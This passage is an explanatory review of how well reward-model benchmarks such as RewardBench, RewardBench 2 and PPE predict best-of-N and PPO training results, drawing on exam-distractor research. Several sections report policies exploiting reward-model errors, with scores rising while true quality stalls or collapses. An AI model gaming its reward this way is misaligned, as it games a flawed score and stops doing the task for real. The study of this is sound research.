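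A mathematical argument that Amos Tversky published in 1964 also favors three options. Suppose an exam has room for 12 options in total. Six questions with two options each allow 2⁶ = 64 different patterns of answers, four questions with three options allow 3⁴ = 81, and three questions with four options allow 4³ = 64. The number of patterns is largest when each question has e ≈ 2.718 options, and the nearest whole number is three. Wolkowitz, Foley and Zurn (2023), in *A Method for Converting 4-Option Multiple-Choice Items to 3-Option Multiple-Choice Items*, note that the result holds only under certain conditions, including that students find all the options worth considering.

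In practice, the wrong options in multiple-choice questions, called distractors, often don't work. Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, examined 1,542 distractors from nursing exams in Hong Kong. They counted a distractor as functioning if at least 5% of students chose it and weak students chose it more often than strong ones. Only 52.2% of the distractors met both conditions, and 10.2% were never chosen. Each of the 514 questions had three distractors. All three functioned in 13.8% of the questions, and none did in 12.3%.

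Tarrant and colleagues then simulated removing the least popular distractor from each question by randomly reassigning the students who chose it to the remaining options. The exams' average reliability, a measure of how consistently they rank students, fell only from 0.76 to 0.75. But asking for fewer distractors does not guarantee good ones. In the medical exams compared in *Decreasing the options’ number in multiple choice questions*, 56% of distractors failed to function in five-option questions, and 44% in three-option questions.

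A benchmark builder can run the same check by counting how many reward models score each rejected answer above the chosen one. If none do, removing that answer doesn't change any model's best-of-k accuracy. The builder doesn't need a simulation to confirm this, because a reward model scores each answer separately and its other scores stay the same. Average pairwise accuracy would fall, since every model got the removed comparisons right.

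Even a good distractor can fall below the 5% threshold if the question is easy. If 86% of students answer correctly, only 14% are left to choose among three distractors, so at least one distractor must fall below 5%. Wolkowitz and colleagues describe an alternative that counts a distractor as non-functioning if fewer than 10% of the students who answer wrongly choose it. The problem is worse for reward models because there are so few of them, and 5% of 20 models is a single model.

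Tarrant and colleagues' other condition, which compares strong and weak students, may be more useful to benchmark builders. A similar comparison of strong and weak reward models can reveal wrong labels, much like the audit of RewardBench 2.

The recommendation of three options does not carry over as easily to reward-model benchmarks. It partly reflects how long students take to read the options and how hard it is for teachers to invent more, whereas language models can easily supply many real mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' tests, increasing the number of rejected solutions from three to nine raised r² from 0.74 to 0.80 for Llama3-8B-Instruct. A rejected answer that fools no current reward model may fool a later one, so a builder who drops it from scoring has reason to keep a copy.

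## Whether a harder benchmark picks better reward models

Developers use benchmark scores mainly to choose a reward model. Kim et al. and Wen et al. tested how well scores predict results, but they used mathematics problems or artificially noisy reward models. Other teams have checked whether the reward models that score highest on the public benchmarks also select better answers or train better policies.

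### Human votes on nine trained models

For PPE, Frick and colleagues picked nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench and used each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same 8,000 prompts.

The untrained model first wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The answer that the reward model scored highest became the chosen one, and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. Frick and colleagues then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one and does not use the reward model again. They put the trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes from users who did not know which model had written which answer.

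| Reward model used in training | Arena score |
|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 |

Each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The best policy scored 38 points above the starting model, which means voters would prefer its answers to the starting model's about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, produced no improvement.

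Among these nine reward models, those that ranked higher on RewardBench tended to rank lower in the votes. (The experiment used the original RewardBench and predates RewardBench 2, but a footnote mark after the name in one of the paper's tables can make it look like "RewardBench2".) The negative correlation is only weak evidence that RewardBench is misleading in general, because all nine had high scores and a correlation over a narrow range is unreliable. It does suggest that by 2024 RewardBench was little help in choosing among the best reward models.

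PPE's own scores did better. Frick and colleagues report that accuracy on its human preference pairs was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena results. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weaker prompt categories instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. Accuracy on the checkable problems, whose wrong answers are natural errors, predicted the Arena results less well.

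The 0.77 is probably too high. Frick and colleagues compared many measures on the same nine reward models, so the best one will look good partly by luck. Even without that problem, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.95. The preference pairs and the final votes also come from the same website, so both reflect its users' tastes.

### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on a larger scale, with 113 reward models. Each model picked one of 16 answers to each prompt from seven established tests of skills including mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and following instructions. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the answers they picked. Of the benchmark's six domains, Factuality correlated most strongly with the results, while Focus and Ties correlated less strongly.

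All the answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a deliberately weak model with no preference training. With stronger models, which made fewer mistakes, results on the seven tests stopped correlating even with one another. The 0.87 correlation therefore applies to a policy that makes many mistakes, and a high benchmark score is less useful for predicting how much best-of-N sampling will improve the answers of a policy that rarely makes them.

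### Lower scores, nearly the same order

RewardBench 2 ranks reward models much as RewardBench does, although scores on it are about 20 points lower. The 0.97 correlation given earlier comes from the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues also used for PPO. Anyone choosing among those 17 would have made nearly the same choice with the easier benchmark.

The three very weak reward models raise this figure. Malik and colleagues made them weak on purpose by training them on preference data with flipped labels, so almost any benchmark would rank them last.

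Malik and colleagues think RewardBench and RewardBench 2 may agree less about other developers' reward models because those developers had tuned their models to the original RewardBench. If so, RewardBench 2's advantage comes partly from being new, and it will shrink as developers tune to that benchmark too.

Small differences in ranking can still matter. The paper lists scores on several benchmarks for all 17 reward models, along with their best-of-16 results. Leaving out the three bad ones gives these correlations:

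| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 results |
|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 |
| PPE, checkable problems | 0.85 |
| PPE, human preferences | 0.88 |

RewardBench 2 did better than RewardBench here, mostly because of two reward models trained only on the Skywork data. Of the 14 reward models, these two ranked fourth and fifth on RewardBench and sixth and seventh on RewardBench 2, but 12th and 13th at picking answers. Their RewardBench 2 scores depend heavily on Focus, where the rejected answers are off-topic. Among reward models built on Tulu 8B SFT, the best one trained on Skywork data scores higher overall than the best one trained on Tulu data (66.7% to 63.5%). Without Focus, it would score slightly lower (61.3% to 61.9%).

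With only 14 reward models, the confidence interval around the 0.65 correlation runs from about 0.18 to 0.88, so the order of the five benchmarks is uncertain. PPE's checkable problems also have an advantage, because two of their five sources, MATH and IFEval, are among the seven tests. Still, PPE's human preference pairs have the highest correlation, and they contain no planted errors. They are ordinary answers from popular chatbots, labelled by users' votes, though Frick and colleagues favoured chatbots that had already been through preference training because they expected those chatbots' answers to be harder to judge.

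### Good scores, little improvement from PPO

Malik and colleagues then used the 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table gives the range of results for each kind of reward model.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with Tulu data or both collections | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
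| Built on a Tulu model, with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a Tulu model, with Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

In the first group, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points, but the trained policies were all within 1.2 points of one another. The reward model that scored 49.8% produced as good a policy as the reward model that scored 68.5%. Low scores did identify the harmful reward models, such as the one that scored 6.1%, which made the policy much worse than before training.

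The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the best at picking answers, but training with them hardly improved the policy. They are built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but had different later training. Two reward models had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes through the data, but one was built on Tulu and the other on Llama. The Llama one scored higher on RewardBench 2 (72.6% against 68.0%) and picked better answers (56.4 against 53.8). After PPO, however, the policy trained with it reached only 54.5, against 60.4 for the policy trained with the Tulu one.

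Both reward models picked from answers by the same model that PPO then trained. The Llama reward model could therefore judge the starting policy's answers, so the problem must have come from something in the training. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They did not identify the cause, and they tested only one policy and three reward models built on Llama.

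Because of these groups, a correlation over all 17 reward models would be misleading. RewardBench 2 scores have a correlation of about 0.72 with the PPO results across all 17, but −0.72 without the three bad reward models. Among the remaining 14, scores on RewardBench, RM-Bench and both parts of PPE also correlate negatively with the PPO results, so harder rejected answers did not solve this problem.

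### The spread of the scores

One possible cause is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that a reward model needs to spread its scores widely over the answers that the policy is likely to write. They measure this with the reward variance:

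$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\bar r(x)$ is the average score of its answers to prompt $x$. Suppose a policy gives one of three answers to the question about Test and one-day cricket, and two reward models score them:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Model A | Model B |
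|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and correct | 20% | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| Correct but rambling | 50% | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| Confuses the two formats | 30% | 0.0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

Model A orders all three pairs correctly. Model B gets one wrong, because it scores the rambling answer below the confused one. On a benchmark made of these pairs, A would get 100% and B 67%.

Now let the policy have one adjustable number $\theta_y$ for each answer, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. A training step of size 1 changes these numbers by

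$$\Delta\theta_y = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

Model A's average score is 0.498, so every difference from the average is tiny. One step with A raises the probability of the clear answer from 20% to 20.1% and the policy's average true quality from 0.500 to 0.501. Model B's average score is 0.31, and one step with B raises the probability to 23.7% and the average quality to 0.515. The improvement is more than ten times as large with B, although B is the less accurate reward model.

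The result is reversed in best-of-N sampling. Model A always picks the best answer, even when it scores that answer only slightly above the others, while B sometimes picks the confused answer over the rambling one. Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. This is consistent with the much stronger correlations that Malik and colleagues found for best-of-N.

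Multiplying all of A's scores by a constant would speed up training on this prompt, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling does not help a reward model that gives widely spread scores to other answers but nearly equal scores to the ones this policy writes. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another, and a benchmark that ranks reward models without considering the policy cannot detect this.

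Razin and colleagues prove that raising the average reward by a given amount takes time at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. Some of their other proofs assume a simplified policy like the one in the example, so they also ran experiments.

In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models, and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the measure of "true" quality. One of the six ranked answers exactly as ArmoRM did, so it was perfectly accurate, but its scores were squeezed together, with a variance of 0.11. The other five had variances of 0.31 to 0.63 and correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers. Yet the perfectly accurate model improved Pythia more slowly than less accurate ones. After the first pass through the data, the improvement in true quality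 had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and a negative correlation with accuracy.

The squeezed reward model is artificial, and because there are only six reward models in total, it strongly affects both correlations. Accuracy also mattered more as training went on. With the imperfect reward models, true quality levelled off sooner and could then fall as the policy learned to exploit their errors. In a separate test with public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy. The score it gave rose the most in training, but without a matching rise in true quality.

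Low variance could explain why the Llama reward models barely changed the Tulu policy. Malik and colleagues cite this work but do not report their own reward models' variances, so the explanation is untested.

### Mistakes that help

Model B's mistake may even be useful. If the policy trained on the true quality in the table, one step would raise the average to 0.534, more than with B. But the clear answer's probability would rise only to 22.0%, because the rambling answer is also above average and would gain probability too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, proves that if the best answer is rare enough at the start, this can make the policy settle on a mediocre one and take arbitrarily long to move on. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer a low score prevents this.

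Shang and colleagues therefore propose a more lenient version of best-of-k accuracy. A reward model passes an item if every rejected answer scores below the chosen one, or if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. They accept the second case because training makes below-average answers less likely anyway. Model B would pass despite its mistake, because it gives the confused answer 0.2, which is below its average of 0.31. But a reward model can also pass while giving the chosen answer a very low score, as long as the rejected answers score below average.

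They tested the idea with 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The lenient score usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. In the main experiment they measured accuracy on the training prompts themselves, so a mismatch between benchmark and training prompts cannot be the only cause of the poor prediction. They report similar trends when measuring accuracy on RewardBench 2.

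Shang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to items whose answers the policy was likely to generate. This did not consistently help, which is some evidence against the view that a benchmark is more useful when its rejected answers resemble the policy's own.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A judge that explains its verdicts can prefer the right answer for a bad reason, such as its bullet points. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two judges that scored almost the same on RewardBench 2 (87.9% and 88.5%). They split the four-answer items into pairs and left out Ties, so these scores are not comparable with standard RewardBench 2 scores. They then used each judge to train the same Qwen3-8B policy. With Qwen3-14B as judge, the policy kept improving. With RRM-32B, the policy's rewards kept rising, but its results on other tests collapsed.

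Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each pair and checked the judges' explanations against it. On RewardBench 2, 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had explanations that did not match the reference, compared with 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.38 with the trained policy's results. A stricter score that required both a correct verdict and a matching explanation correlated at 0.92.

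There were only about seven judges, and the one collapse could account for much of the difference. Two of the judges had also been trained to give matching explanations. The stricter score requires a written explanation, so it cannot be used on a reward model that returns only a number. The comparison does suggest a way to make a benchmark harder without new rejected answers, by checking what a judge's explanation identifies in the existing ones.

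### Testing the subject the policy will train on

A benchmark can predict training results well if it covers the same subject as the training. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues built CARB, a benchmark of 8,576 four-answer items about ten cultures. They induced errors in the rejected answers by giving language models reference material that did not match the question.

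The CARB experiment used 17 reward models, built on various base models, to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with GRPO, a relative of PPO. CARB scores explained over 60% of the variation in how well the resulting policies did on tests of cultural knowledge, while scores on a translated version of RewardBench explained less than 10%. A benchmark with induced errors can therefore still predict the results of training. The comparison does not isolate the effect of difficulty, because CARB also differs from the translated RewardBench in subject, prompts and number of answers. GPT-4o helped build CARB and graded some of the policies' answers, so its preferences may have affected both the benchmark and the policies' results.

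Ma and colleagues likewise report that Personalized RewardBench predicts best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks do. They judged those results by how well the responses met individual users' needs, which the benchmark also tests.

### The leaders on RewardBench 2

The RewardBench 2 paper lists these six models at the top:

| Model | Type | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 84.1 |
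| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | Judge | 82.1 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | Judge | 80.5 |
| PGRM | Reward model | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Reward model | 78.4 |

The top model's average has a standard error of roughly 1.1 points, mostly from the small Ties, Math and Precise Instruction Following domains, so its 2-point lead could be due to chance. Newer judges score higher in other papers, but often in an easier format. For example, Lai and colleagues report 93.4% for GPT-5's chat version and 93.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning, both on pairs of answers.

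Malik and colleagues consider the ranking a reasonable guide to which reward model to download for best-of-N sampling. For PPO, they instead advise developers to follow the leading model's recipe by training a new reward model on similar data, starting from a model in the same family as the policy. The top-ranked Skywork model is built on Llama 3.1 8B, so in their experiment it would have belonged to the group that picked the best answers but barely improved the Tulu policy.
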